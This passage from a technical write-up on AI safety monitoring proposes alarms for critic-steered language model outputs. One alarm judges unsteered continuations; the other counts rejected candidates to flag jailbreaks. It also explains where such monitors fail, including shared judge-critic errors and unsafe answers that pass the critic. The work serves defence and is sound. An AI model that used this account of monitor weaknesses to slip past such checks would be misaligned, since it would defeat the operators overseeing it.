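A monitor can also work without the critic's score. At a few points in a steered answer, the base model finishes the text several times without steering, and a separate judge scores the results. The critic did not select these endings, so the winner's curse does not inflate their average score, although the judge may share some of the critic's errors.

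Even a few checks take a lot of compute. Drawing 20 continuations after 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens of a 500-token answer takes 20,000 extra tokens, or 40 times the length of the answer. The continuations also come from the unsteered model, which might return to a refusal where the steered model carries on. To estimate the actual risk, an operator would have to sample steered continuations and run the critic on those as well.

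Two studies have tested components of this method for other purposes, but neither tests fresh continuations as an alarm on steered text. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* simulates several continuations for each candidate token, but uses them to steer. Karne used eight judged samples per request to measure whether a model would comply, but did not monitor an answer in progress.

### Rejected candidates as evidence

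The easiest information to collect is a record of what the search rejected. Suppose the critic rejects 14% of answers to ordinary prompts and 95% of answers to a jailbreak, with independent errors. A system that stops and alerts someone after five rejections in a row would catch 77% of such jailbreaks and interrupt about 5 in 100,000 ordinary requests. It would let an unsafe answer through on the other 23% of jailbreaks, compared with 64% for a system that draws up to 20 answers. When steering works on tokens, the equivalent record is how much of the base model's probability the filter removed at each step.

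Logging the number of rejections takes almost no extra compute, because the critic has already scored these candidates. Stroebl and colleagues indirectly support using this number as an alarm. They found that programming problems that needed more attempts tended to be harder and more prone to false passes. They did not test such an alarm, and shared errors would weaken it. If the critic passes half of the unsafe answers to a jailbreak, it will reject five in a row only 3% of the time. Harmless questions about sensitive subjects could also produce long runs of rejections, so false alarms would mostly affect the people who ask them.
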